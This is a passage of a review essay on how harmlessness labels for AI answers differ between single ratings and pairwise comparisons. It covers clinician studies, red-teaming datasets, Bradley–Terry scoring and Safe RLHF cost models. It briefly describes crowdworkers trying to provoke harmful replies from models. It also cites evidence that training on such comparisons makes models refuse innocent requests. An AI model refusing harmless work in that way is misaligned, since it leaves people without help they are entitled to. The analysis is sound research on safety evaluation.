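*Fully Open Meditron* (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. It also used MOOVE, so its data may overlap with Elhassan and colleagues' data. Its comparison covers 204 human raters and an AI judge, which saw both answers, picked a winner or declared a tie, and scored each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows how much higher the chosen answer scored on average.

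| Criterion | Human raters | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance and completeness | +1.05 | +0.32 |
| Clarity | +0.87 | +0.22 |
| Harmlessness | +0.76 | +0.03 |
| Communication | +0.66 | +0.24 |
| Fairness | +0.48 | +0.03 |

The human raters clearly favoured answers they considered less harmful. But they also gave the chosen answer higher scores on all nine criteria, even fairness, which many clinical questions hardly raise. This could be because the raters' general preference influenced every score, or because good answers tend to be good in every way.

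The AI judge's choices were almost unrelated to its own harmlessness scores. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues conclude that the judge is worse than clinicians at detecting differences in harm, and they advise against using its harmlessness scores to decide whether a model is safe to deploy. They are probably right, though some of the clinicians' larger gap could come from their choices influencing their scores. Scores from clinicians who had not made the choice would help show whether this happened.

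### Preferred models and failing models

Elhassan and colleagues base much of their argument on rankings of models. They used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the choices into a preference strength for each AI model, and compared this with the share of its harmlessness scores that were failures. Three of their models illustrate the mismatch:

| Model | Preference strength | Average harmlessness | Harmlessness failures |
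|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 0.92 | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 1.19 | 6.8% |

The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that clinicians would prefer GPT-OSS-120B to Llama 3.3 70B about 79 percent of the time. But GPT-OSS-120B had the highest failure rate in the study, while Llama 3.3 70B had one of the lowest.

This seems to conflict with the individual comparisons, in which clinicians rarely chose the more harmful answer. The most likely explanation is that the models answered different questions. Suppose model X answers only hard questions, always scoring −1 for harmlessness while its rival scores −2. Model Y answers only easy questions, always scoring +1 while its rival scores +2. Clinicians who always choose the less harmful answer will rank X first and Y last, even though every answer from X is a failure and none from Y is.

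When a clinician chooses between two answers to the same question, the question's difficulty cancels out, much as category normalization removes differences between kinds of harm. A failure rate, however, depends on how difficult the questions are. In the MOOVE data, 31.2 percent of harmlessness scores in pathology were failures, compared with 1.4 percent in reproductive health. If two models both failed at exactly these rates, a model with half its questions in pathology and half in reproductive health would have an overall failure rate of 16 percent, while a model with a tenth in pathology and the rest in reproductive health would have a rate of 4 percent.

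Elhassan and colleagues warn against reading the table as a safety ranking, because the models faced different cases. Specialists often selected models relevant to their own work, and only some models had to interpret images such as electrocardiograms, a task with frequent failures. The same warning applies to the mismatch between preference and safety, which Elhassan and colleagues nevertheless present as their central finding. A fair test would compare the models on the same cases.

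Some of the published figures also conflict with each other. Elhassan and colleagues write that some of the most preferred models had negative average scores for harmlessness and accuracy. But in their table, the harmlessness averages range from 0.58 to 1.19, and only the ninth-ranked model has a negative accuracy average (−0.09). They mention 13 models but list 12. They also report harmlessness failure rates of 22 percent for shorter questions and 37 percent for longer ones, though no model in the table exceeds 18 percent.

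The reported rank correlation between preference and harmlessness failures is −0.64. This could mean that preferred models fail less often, if preference was measured by strength, or more often, if it was measured by rank number. Across the 12 models in the table, the correlation is only about 0.06 in size either way. A correlation near zero would still fit the claim that preference doesn't track safety across models, but with 12 models and different questions it is weak evidence.

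### Length, clarity and completeness

To find out what drives the choices, Elhassan and colleagues tried to predict them from three groups of features. The safety group contains the accuracy and harmlessness scores. The surface group contains the length of the answer and the clinicians' scores for clarity and completeness. The behaviour group records whether an answer refused to help or recommended escalating the case. They measured how well each group predicted the choices with McFadden's pseudo-R²,

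R² = 1 − ℓ(fitted) / ℓ(null),

where ℓ(fitted) is the log-likelihood of the choices under the fitted model and ℓ(null) is their log-likelihood under a model without any features. A value of 0 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect prediction.

The surface group scored 0.588, the safety group 0.551 and the behaviour group 0.0002. The difference between the first two is small. The surface features gave the clinician's actual choice a geometric mean probability of about 75 percent, compared with about 73 percent for the safety scores. Surface features had a larger advantage in some specialties, especially urology.

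The two groups of features also overlap heavily. All the features together scored 0.731, far less than the sum of the separate values, so clear and complete answers were mostly the accurate and harmless ones too. Completeness is hardly a surface feature in medicine, since an answer about chest pain that omits a warning sign is both less complete and more dangerous. Of the three surface features, only length is independent of the clinicians' opinions. Chosen answers were longer on average, which may be because clinicians prefer long answers or because those answers had more useful content. The analysis shows that clinicians care about more than their scores for accuracy and harmlessness, but it doesn't show that presentation matters more to them than safety.

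### A changed question or a changed mode

The clinicians were asked which answer was better, not which was less harmful. A clinician can pick a thorough answer over a vaguer one that she scored a point higher for harmlessness without contradicting herself, if she thinks the extra information is worth a small risk. The 4 percent of cases where the choice and the harm ratings disagree may therefore be deliberate trade-offs, mistakes or a mixture.

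When Elhassan and colleagues correct their ranking, they treat a clinician's choice as an error if she scored the rejected answer higher for harmlessness or accuracy. They reverse the choice and then recalculate preference strengths. Based on the published rates, this affects at most about 6 percent of the comparisons with complete scores. The correction gives safety priority over every other quality, however small the difference in safety. An answer that recommends nothing may be perfectly harmless, and under this rule it would beat a far more useful answer with a slightly lower harmlessness score. The correction also leaves ties unchanged, including choices between two equally dangerous answers.

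The evaluation mode depends on what the clinicians could see when they scored the answers. Elhassan and colleagues explain the scale and how they filtered the data, but they don't say whether both answers were in view during scoring, or whether the clinicians chose first or scored first.

If the clinicians could see both answers while rating them, the scores are joint ratings, and the study shows only the effect of changing the question and the response scale. This seems likely, since they had to compare the answers anyway.

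If the clinicians saw and scored the answers one at a time, their choices and harm ratings differed in the question, the scale and the mode of evaluation. A contradiction rate of 4 percent would then be evidence that the mode rarely reverses clinicians' judgments of harm, unless the other two differences canceled its effect. The evaluation would still not be fully separate, because clinicians would remember the first answer when they scored the second. In either case, the study could not show that pairwise comparison itself makes clinicians care less about harm.

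A better test would keep the question fixed. Clinicians could score one answer for harmlessness without seeing the other, then score the other some weeks later. They could then see both answers together, score each again and choose the less harmful one. This would separate the effect of seeing the answers together from the effect of choosing between them instead of scoring them.

### Other studies with both kinds of label

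*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes more clearly what reviewers saw. They read two anonymous answers side by side, first scored each for safety from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), and also ranked them for helpfulness and balance. The safety scores are therefore joint ratings. As in the MOOVE data, the absolute ratings and the comparisons measure different things, so an answer can be rated safer and ranked lower for helpfulness without contradiction.

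The human evaluation in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) better isolates the effect of changing the question. Clinicians read 100 posts from patients, each with two anonymous AI answers, and compared every pair on seven criteria, including safety and risk management as well as overall preference. They always judged the two answers together and gave the same kind of judgment, so if a clinician called one answer safer but preferred the other, the difference must have come from the question. Because the clinicians never scored an answer alone, their labels contain no information about separate evaluation.

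*CAREBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle risks to children, comes closer to the missing experiment. Specialists gave 130 verdicts on whether an answer was acceptable and 104 pairwise preferences, all on major mental illness or the use of AI in place of a therapist. Parents compared another 802 pairs. When a request could lead to a child being harmed, they considered whether the answer would materially help someone cause that harm.

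An acceptability verdict is an absolute rating, so labels like these could reveal a conflict if the same specialist rated each answer and also chose between them. She would have reversed her judgment only if she preferred an answer she had called unacceptable to one she had called acceptable, and if both questions were about harm. Choosing an unacceptable answer over a worse one would be consistent with her ratings.

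## What a pairwise harmlessness label records

A rater's verdicts on single answers can conflict with her choices between answers only if she gives both and nobody has told her to keep them consistent. The largest public collections of harmlessness labels rarely meet both conditions. The AI company Anthropic had raters compare answers but not judge each one separately. In two datasets from Peking University, raters both judged and ranked answers, but a rule kept most conflicts from appearing.

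### Choosing the more harmful reply

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues hired American crowdworkers to talk with Anthropic's language models. In one version of the task, known as red teaming, the workers tried to provoke harmful replies, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery. After each message, a worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from there. The main dataset contains about 44,000 of these comparisons.

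The researchers deliberately left harm undefined and let the workers rely on their own intuitions. Workers could indicate how strong their preference was, and the researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. A pair of dangerous replies therefore produces the same kind of label as a pair of polite refusals, provided the worker clearly preferred one reply in each pair.

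The workers' goal may also have influenced their choices. Someone trying to make an AI system misbehave has a reason to pick the reply that will lead to worse ones, even if the other reply is more offensive in itself. Bai and colleagues think that steering conversations towards harm made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to have workers choose the better reply. When the researchers labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, including some about helpfulness, they agreed with the workers only about 63 percent of the time.

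*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that the red-teaming workers also rated, at the end of each conversation, how successful they had been at making the AI say something bad, on a scale from 0 to 4. The same people gave both comparisons and absolute ratings, over 38,961 conversations. The two could not directly contradict each other, because a comparison was about two replies and the rating was about the whole conversation and the worker's own success.

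To relate the comparisons to workers' ratings of attack success, Ganguli and colleagues trained a reward model on the comparisons and took its lowest score in each conversation. Conversations that workers rated as more successful attacks tended to have lower scores, meaning more harmful replies. Among models trained with human feedback, scores improved with model size, but workers' ratings showed no clear trend. This difference is weak evidence that the two formats conflict, because those models had been trained to score well on the same kind of reward model.

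The ratings were not very reliable either. Three reviewers read 1,000 of the conversations and re-rated the attacks. Agreement among the reviewers and the original worker was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Ganguli and colleagues also tried asking workers how harmful the replies were, which would have been closer to a harmlessness rating, but they saw no clear signal and did not report the results.

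*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of Anthropic's dataset, says the dataset introduced the helpful and harmless objectives that later models such as Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama 2 adopted. It also cites evidence that training on the dataset's comparisons can make a model refuse innocent requests. The pairwise format may contribute, because a label that marks one reply as less harmful does not show whether both were already harmless. Other features of the data could have the same effect, and the audit does not attribute the refusals to the format.

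### A verdict before the ranking

For the *BeaverTails* dataset, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had more than 70 crowdworkers label answers in two stages. In the first, a worker read a question with one answer and checked the answer against 14 kinds of harm, including violence, financial crime and invasion of privacy. The answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk of any kind. An answer to a dangerous question could still count as safe if it removed the danger, for example by explaining why the plan in the question was illegal. In the second stage, a worker saw several answers to the same question and ranked them twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness.

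The larger version of the dataset has safety verdicts for 333,963 question-and-answer pairs. It also has 361,903 comparisons on each of the two qualities. Alpaca-7B generated the answers, as it did in the study by Bansal and colleagues. Many of the questions came from Anthropic's red-teaming conversations.

At first, workers gave the verdict and the rankings in a single step. They and the researchers disagreed so often about what counted as a harmless answer to a harmful question that much of the ranking data was unusable. After the task was split, agreement in quality checks rose by about 15 percent. The new procedure also introduced the list of 14 harms, so separating the verdict from the ranking may not have caused all of the improvement.

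Workers agreed with each other on 81.7 percent of the safety verdicts but only 60.9 percent of the harmlessness comparisons. Chance agreement would be about 50 percent for either. Many comparisons involved two answers with the same verdict, which are harder to tell apart than a safe answer and an unsafe one, so the gap does not show that people judge harm better one answer at a time.

The guidelines also made the ranking broader than the verdict. Between two safe answers, workers were supposed to prefer the one with more objective evidence, a more neutral position or less legal risk. A flat refusal was safe, but a refusal with useful advice ranked higher. The label for such a pair records which answer handled a dangerous question better, and both answers may be harmless.

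### A reversal that counts as an error

BeaverTails workers had to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one. The guidelines call any other order "a logical error". The workers could see the first-stage verdicts while ranking and had instructions to use them.

This rule makes a judgment reversal almost impossible to observe. If one answer is safe and the other unsafe, the rule determines the order. If both have the same verdict, either order is consistent with it. The final labels would therefore show no reversals even if many workers changed their minds on seeing the answers side by side. By contrast, the clinicians in the study by Elhassan and colleagues occasionally chose an answer they had scored as more harmful.

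A worker who disagreed with a verdict could flag it. She still had to rank the answers, using the verdict she thought was right, and the research team then reviewed the comparison. Ji and colleagues describe these cases as rare. Workers may have agreed with nearly all the verdicts, or found it easier to accept a doubtful one than to flag it.

The rule makes sense as quality control. If "safe" and "less harmful" refer to the same standard, nobody should call an answer safe and then rank an unsafe one above it. But a comparison of verdicts and rankings would need to test whether people apply the same standard in both formats. BeaverTails can't provide that test because the rule requires the two to agree, so their agreement is only evidence that workers followed the guidelines.

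Peking University researchers collected verdicts before rankings in two more projects. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used the BeaverTails procedure to train a language model, and *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduced a successor to the BeaverTails dataset. The new dataset has verdicts on 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, covers 19 kinds of harm, and includes 166,800 comparisons. Raters also recorded whether the harm in each unsafe answer was minor, moderate or severe.

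### AI raters and written rules

Developers have increasingly used AI models to label harm. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human harmlessness labels with feedback from a model that followed written principles, partly to make the standard more transparent. The paper counted both harm to the user and help with a user's harmful plans as harmfulness, a definition that Anthropic's earlier crowdworkers did not have to follow. For PKU-SafeRLHF, at least 28 people worked with an AI model to label the data. Ji, Hong and colleagues say this collaboration made the labels much more consistent.

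The written rule can decide which answers count as safe. *CourtGuard* (2026), a method for judging safety under different written policies, applied a rubric based on the harm categories of the industry group MLCommons to answers from PKU-SafeRLHF. Some verdicts changed, mostly for borderline answers that presented facts neutrally but could still help someone cause harm. Neither verdict is obviously mistaken, since the two rules define safe answers differently. Different rubrics also complicate tests of formats with AI raters, because if a model scores answers under one rubric and compares them under another, a disagreement may come from the rubrics rather than the number of answers shown.

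Published work from 2025 and 2026 uses several formats. OpenAI's work on safe completions used joint ratings of safety. *CourtGuard* concerns verdicts under a written policy. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained models on comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, then had GPT-4o score the results. Such pipelines may train a system on comparisons and report its safety as an absolute score, so it matters how much a developer can learn about absolute harm from a comparison.

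### The missing constant

To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which Brocai and Becker used to rank school texts. Let x be a prompt, y₁ and y₂ two answers to it, and r(x,y) the score of an answer, with higher scores meaning less harmful. The model sets the probability that a rater prefers y₁ at

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

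The function σ is called the logistic function. Training adjusts the scores until the choices that raters actually made are as probable as possible.

Now add a constant c(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x. The constant can be a different number for each prompt. The new difference is

[r(x,y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x,y₂) + c(x)] = r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂).

The constant cancels, so every probability stays the same. Both sets of scores fit the comparisons equally well, and more comparisons of the same kind would not help choose between them.

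Suppose one user asks how to cheat people out of their savings and another asks how to hurt a neighbour. The fraud prompt gets two answers, a refusal and a script for a scam phone call. The injury prompt gets two harmful answers, one that encourages violence and one that also explains how to carry it out. The table shows two sets of invented scores for these answers, with zero as the boundary between harmful and harmless. The second set adds 5 to the score of each injury answer.

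| Prompt and answer | First scores | Second scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud: refuses | 2 | 2 |
| Fraud: writes a scam script | −1 | −1 |
| Injury: encourages violence | −2 | 3 |
| Injury: encourages and explains it | −4 | 1 |

Both sets predict that 95 percent of raters will prefer the refusal to the scam script, and that 88 percent will prefer the encouragement alone to the encouragement with instructions. But in the first set, both injury answers count as harmful and rank below the scam script. In the second, both count as harmless and rank above the script, and the encouragement alone also ranks above the refusal. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore do not determine which answers are harmful or how answers to different prompts rank.

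A trained reward model's constants are not random, because the model uses the same network for every prompt and what it learns about one dangerous request can carry over to another. This is probably why the lowest scores in Ganguli and colleagues' conversations tracked the workers' ratings to some extent. But the comparisons alone do not guarantee such agreement, and Bai and colleagues warn that their scores are "not directly meaningful" and interpret only the differences between them.

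A developer who only wants the least harmful of several answers to one prompt can ignore the constant, because it shifts all their scores equally. For the same reason, it doesn't affect which answer scores highest if she subtracts a fixed multiple of a harm score from a helpfulness score. She needs the constant to block every answer more harmful than some threshold, report what share of answers is harmful, or find the prompts with the most harmful answers.

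Even between two answers to one prompt, the gap measures how much raters agree on which is worse, not how much more harm that answer does. If 95 percent of raters agree that one answer is worse, the gap is about 2.9, whether the difference is an extra insult or a risk to someone's life. Small but obvious differences in harm can therefore produce larger gaps than serious differences that are hard to judge. Bai and colleagues recorded preference strength, which might have helped with this, but they did not use it in training.

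### Fraud and injury under separate prompts

People in the experiment by Sunstein and colleagues gave higher punitive awards when they compared an injury with a financial wrong. Raters of AI answers seldom make such a comparison, because two answers to the same request usually involve the same kind of wrong, such as fraud or violence. The wrongs can differ, though, as when one model asked how to get back at a former partner suggests a threat and another reveals her address.

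Single ratings may not provide the comparison either. If people judge each answer against others of its kind (category normalization), a rater may give very bad fraud advice the same score as moderately bad advice about violence. The two scores would then appear to be on the same scale, even though each was relative to its own category.

So developers may get no comparison between kinds of harm from either format. This is an inference from how raters see the answers and from the research on punitive damages, since none of the AI studies above tested it. It is more convincing for scores than for verdicts such as those in BeaverTails, because a rater can say whether an answer poses any risk without deciding how bad it is for an answer of its kind. But since her verdict doesn't record how bad the answer is, developers can't learn from it whether an unsafe answer about fraud is worse than one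 about violence.

The severity levels in PKU-SafeRLHF could help raters compare different kinds of harm, because they apply the same criteria to every kind. Minor harm is brief, and people can recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and requires professionals or the government to respond. Severe harm is widespread and lasting, and calls for a national or international response. Raters who follow these definitions are less likely to judge a fraud only against other frauds. However, a serious fraud and a serious assault against one person would probably both count as moderate, so three levels leave many harms unranked against each other. Ji and colleagues used the levels to train a content filter, but the formula for their harm score uses only the verdicts of safe or unsafe.

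### Giving the scale a zero

Safe RLHF uses verdicts to supply the missing constant. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly.) Dai and colleagues trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, in which a higher cost C means a more harmful answer. For each pair, with y₁ now the more harmful answer, training minimises

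−log σ(C(x,y₁) − C(x,y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(x,y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(x,y₂)),

where s is +1 for an answer that raters called unsafe and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the Bradley–Terry model. The other two push the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe answers below it. Dai and colleagues interpret each verdict as a comparison with an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the boundary and has a cost of zero.

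In the example above, an answer's cost is its score with the sign reversed. Suppose that raters call both injury answers unsafe. The first set of scores gives costs of 2 and 4, which make those verdicts 88 and 98 percent likely. The second set gives costs of −3 and −1, which make the same verdicts 5 and 27 percent likely. Training would therefore rule out the second set, although it fits the comparisons perfectly.

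The verdicts put zero in the right place only if raters use the same boundary for every kind of harm. If they are more tolerant of fraud than of violence, the cost model will learn the same difference. The verdicts also provide little information about how to rank answers that everyone considers unsafe. Unanimous verdicts raise the costs of both the scam script and the violent instructions without showing which should be higher.

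Dai and colleagues then trained the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average cost below a limit. Because the limit applies to the average, harmless answers can offset harmful ones. With a limit of zero, nine answers with a cost of −1 each would offset one with a cost of 8. Whether costs are comparable between prompts therefore affects how much harm the training allows.

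A verdict and a ranking can also push an answer's cost in opposite directions. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives an example with two answers. One is very safe, and its cost is fixed at −0.9. Raters also call the other safe but rank it as slightly more harmful, so the ranking pushes its cost up while the verdict pushes it down. Five answers to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five verdicts, so the ranking counts twice as much. The best cost for the second answer is then about 0.1, which the cost model would treat as unsafe even though raters called the answer safe.

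This failure is possible, but whether it occurs depends on how training weights the two kinds of label. In Dai and colleagues' published formula, each comparison repeats the verdicts, so the ranking and the verdict on the second answer count equally. The best cost for the second answer is then −0.45, which is on the safe side. The conflict also weakens if training can lower the cost of the very safe answer, because that satisfies the ranking without changing the second answer's cost.

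### Measured effects of combining labels

After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of Alpaca-7B's answers that human raters considered harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent on a set of test prompts. This drop came from the whole procedure, including new red-teaming prompts added from the second round on, so it does not show how much the verdicts contributed.

The BeaverTails paper has a more useful comparison. Ji and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in several ways and used GPT-4 to compare each new version's answers with the original model's.

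| Labels used to reduce harm | Win rate for harmlessness | Win rate for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings and safety verdicts (Safe RLHF) | 82.6% | 85.6% |
| Highest output of 14 harm classifiers | 64.5% | 74.0% |
| Average output of 14 harm classifiers | 59.1% | 69.4% |
| One ranking for helpfulness and harm together | 68.6% | 65.1% |
| Anthropic's comparisons | 66.2% | 64.9% |

A classifier here is a model that estimates the probability that an answer contains one kind of harm. Adding rankings to absolute labels apparently made the training much more effective. One likely reason is that a ranking distinguishes between two unsafe answers, so a model that starts out giving terrible answers is rewarded for slightly better ones. The study gives weaker evidence that adding absolute labels to rankings helps, because the two versions trained without absolute labels also differed in other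 ways. One mixed helpfulness with harm, and the other used different conversations.

Dai and colleagues come closer to testing what the verdicts add. They write that without the verdicts, their method reduces to multiplying the cost by a fixed weight and subtracting it from the helpfulness score. They tried seven fixed weights, and none worked as well as adjusting the weight during training. This fits the algebra above, because a fixed weight does not need a zero point on the cost scale, but a rule that changes the weight when the average cost exceeds a limit does need one. However, the experiment tested the adjustable weight and did not compare cost models trained with and without verdicts.

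The comparison in PKU-SafeRLHF has a similar limitation. Ji, Hong and colleagues trained each of three versions of Alpaca in two ways, once on a single overall preference and once on separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness with safety verdicts. The win rate for harmlessness was higher with the separate labels, at 86.5 percent against 86.1 for the oldest version, 94.0 against 88.6 for the second and 92.5 against 86.8 for the third. The training method changed along with the labels, so the gain could come from either.

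Ji, Hong and colleagues also asked people to grade the safety of answers and compared the grades with the cost model's output. A cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, where the graders drew the line between unsafe and safe. This is probably because the training included verdicts as well as rankings, since rankings alone could have put zero anywhere. The researchers instead present it as a sign that a model trained on rankings can give meaningful scores to single answers.

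### Safe-first relabelling

Another method uses verdicts to change the comparisons themselves. Liang and colleagues tested a simple version in which the more helpful answer wins if both are safe, and the less harmful one wins otherwise. They then trained models on these choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which does not use a separate reward model. They compared the result with Safe RLHF, with BFPO, which combines helpfulness and harmlessness into a single ranking, and with Reward Soup, which trains a model for each goal and averages them. The table shows the harmlessness scores GPT-4o gave each method, where higher is better.

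| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-first relabelling | 6.37 | 6.53 | 6.31 |
| BFPO | 5.66 | 5.94 | 5.89 |
| Safe RLHF | 7.48 | 8.44 | 8.47 |
| Reward Soup | 8.65 | 8.60 | 8.70 |

Safe-first relabelling did worse than Safe RLHF on all three models, though part of the difference may come from DPO rather than the labels. Reward Soup did best without setting a limit on harm. For Mistral-7B, Safe RLHF was also much less helpful, with a GPT-4o helpfulness score of 3.40 compared with 4.90 for the safe-first model. Perspective API, which measures how toxic the wording is, rated the safe-first answers as less toxic than Safe RLHF's for both Llama models and slightly more toxic for Mistral-7B. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on what counts as harm.

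Relabelling does not supply the missing constant. Once the researchers have used the verdicts to pick winners, they are left with only a choice between two answers to the same prompt, and any constant still cancels. The label is also harder to interpret, because it does not show on its own whether the winner was the more helpful of two safe answers, a safe answer that beat an unsafe one, or the less harmful of two unsafe ones.

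### Comparing answers to different prompts

A more direct remedy is to show raters answers to two different prompts, together with the prompts, and ask which answer is more harmful. In the invented example, a developer could have raters compare the scam script with the encouragement to violence. Under the first set of scores, 73 percent would consider the script less harmful, compared with only 2 percent under the second. The developer can use this comparison to distinguish the two sets because the constants for the two prompts no longer cancel.

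Raters don't need to compare every pair of prompts. If they compare fraud with injury and injury with invasion of privacy, the Bradley–Terry model also predicts how fraud compares with invasion of privacy. In principle, 999 pairs are enough to fix the relative positions of 1,000 prompts, provided the pairs connect all the prompts and enough raters judge each pair to give a precise probability. Adding the same amount to every prompt's score would leave these predictions unchanged, so at least one verdict is also needed to establish where harm begins.

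Anthropic's workers compared replies within one conversation, and the Peking University raters ranked answers to one question, so neither dataset can show how well this would work. Sunstein and colleagues found that people agree less when the harms are of different kinds, which suggests that each link would need more raters than a same-prompt comparison. The results could also depend on which links the developer chooses. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that an answer has the same score whatever it is compared with, but punitive awards for injury depended on what people had considered first. If raters react the same way to AI answers, advice about violence could land higher or lower on the scale depending on whether the developer linked it to fraud or to something worse.

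## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the main cases. A strict reversal means the order of the options changed, and a shift means only the gap between them changed. A broken tie means two options got equal scores but one won the comparison.

| Case | In view | Asked alone | Asked together | Same people in both? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charities with high and low overhead | One or two | How much to give, in dollars | The same, from one budget | No | Strict reversal |
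| Injury and fraud | One, then another after a comparison | How much punishment, 0 to 8 or dollars | The same | Yes, but for different cases | Shift |
| Drug, toxic land and coal plant | One or two | How unethical, 1 to 10 | Which is more unethical, −5 to 5 | No | Strict reversal |
| Drug price with equal harm | One or four | How unethical, 1 to 10 | The same | No | Shift in some versions |
| Hiring a cleaner | One or two | How likely to accept, 0 to 10 | The same | No | Reversal, but the separate gap is uncertain |
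| Train dilemmas | One or two | Which act to choose | The same, with time for one act | No | Reversal, partly due to the time limit |
| Train dilemmas without inaction | One or two | How moral, 1 to 10 | Which is more moral, −5 to 5 | No | Small strict reversal |
| Settlements with a neighbour | One or two | How acceptable, on a rating scale | Which is more acceptable | No | Strict reversal |
| Job candidates | One or two | Whom to hire | The same | No | Reversal, but the separate gap is uncertain |
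| Alpaca's answers | One or two | How good, 1 to 7 | Which is better | No | Mostly ties in one format, some opposite winners |
| Answers that differ only in style | One or two | How well it follows the rules, 1 to 7 | Which follows them better | Yes, the same AI judges | Ties broken |
| Medical answers | Probably two throughout | How harmless, −2 to +2 | Which is better | Yes | Many ties broken, few opposite winners |

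For the charities, the cleaner and the job candidates, the order changed between separate and joint evaluation even though the scale stayed the same. In all three, people decided what to do with money. When people judged how wrong an act was, the experiments showed a strict reversal only if the scale changed too. With a constant scale, the ratings for drug prices and train dilemmas moved closer together, and the awards for injury and fraud shifted, but none of these studies showed a change of order. So it is worth checking the response format before attributing a reversal to the number of cases people saw.

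### A change of response format

Psychologists knew that people can rank two options differently depending on how they are asked to answer long before they studied the effect of how many options a person sees. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, compared choosing with a task called matching. In one problem from that study, as described by Hsee and colleagues, two candidates were considered for a job as a production engineer. Candidate A scored 86 for technical ability and 76 for human relations, while candidate B scored 78 and 91. Most people who had to choose picked A.

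In the matching task, people saw the same two candidates with one score missing, and filled in a number that would make the candidates equally attractive. If someone gives A a human relations score of 79, she implies that A's real score of 76 is too low to match B, and therefore that she prefers B. Most answers implied this preference, although most people in the choice task chose A.

Contingent weighting explains the difference by letting the weight of an attribute depend on the task. In a simplified version, a candidate's value is

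value = w × technical score + (1 − w) × human relations score.

A is 8 points ahead on the first score and 15 behind on the second, so A wins if 8w is greater than 15(1 − w), or w is above about 0.65. Suppose a person uses a w of 0.7 when she chooses and 0.6 when she matches. She picks A in the choice task and fills in 79 in the matching task. Her views about engineers needn't have changed, and she had both candidates in front of her each time.

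Tversky and his co-authors called the pattern the prominence effect, because the more important attribute gets more weight in choice than in matching. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, extended it to other kinds of answer. People favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they chose between options, or said how strongly they preferred one, than when they matched options or put a money value on them. Rating scales fell in between. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that the pattern arises because the prominent attribute weighs more when the task is to tell options apart than when it is to make them equal.

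These results apply to the drug experiments by Paharia and colleagues because the comparative question there asked for a strength-of-preference judgment. If most people regard harm to patients as the most important attribute, the change of format alone would have pushed them towards condemning the sale. The experiments had no joint-rating group, so the size of any such push is unknown.

Format also matters because of the compatibility effect, which came up in the air-quality study. In *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990) used it to explain a reversal between two gambles. People often choose a gamble with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but demand a higher price for the second, apparently because pricing a gamble draws attention to the size of the prize.

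There is better evidence that format affects people's judgments than that it does so by changing the weight they give each attribute. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that people ordered gambles differently when they rated the gambles' attractiveness than when they named buying prices, but the data did not fit this explanation, which is called contingent weighting. The researchers think people instead combine the information differently for each kind of answer. Under either explanation, anyone who collects labels has the same practical problem, which is that the format can change the order.

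Format can't explain every reversal, however. The order changed with the same kind of answer for the music dictionaries, the job candidates and the gambles in *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*

Hsee and colleagues report that knowing the market range for harmonic distortion removed the reversal for compact-disc changers. But when Nowlis and Simonson told people that microwave ovens cost between $99 and $299, the reversal between choosing and rating remained. Missing information seems to cause the first kind of reversal but not the second. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because most people already have some idea of what a microwave costs, and few know anything about harmonic distortion.

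For harmlessness labels, this explanation predicts that a rater's choice will follow the kind of harm they consider most important, while lesser concerns will have more effect on their scores. Suppose one answer gives a dangerous instruction politely and another gives a slightly less dangerous one with an insult. A rater who thinks danger matters most should choose the second as less harmful, even if the insult gives it a lower harmlessness score than the first. If clinicians are instead asked which answer is better, they may treat accuracy as most important, and their choices should then follow accuracy. In the data from Elhassan and colleagues, clinicians went against their own accuracy scores about half as often as against their harmlessness scores. This fits the prediction, but accuracy scores may also have been easier to give consistently.

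### Attributes that are hard to judge alone

Evaluability explains the charity experiment best. A quantity can have little effect on people's judgments when they have no reference point for it. In a survey that Hsee and colleagues describe, Desvousges and colleagues (1992) asked separate groups how much they would pay to save migrating birds from uncovered oil ponds. On average, people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

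The explanation also fits the drug sale. It fits the train dilemmas less well, since it doesn't predict a move towards doing nothing, the option with the most deaths. It only partly fits the job candidates, because every employer knew the average score.

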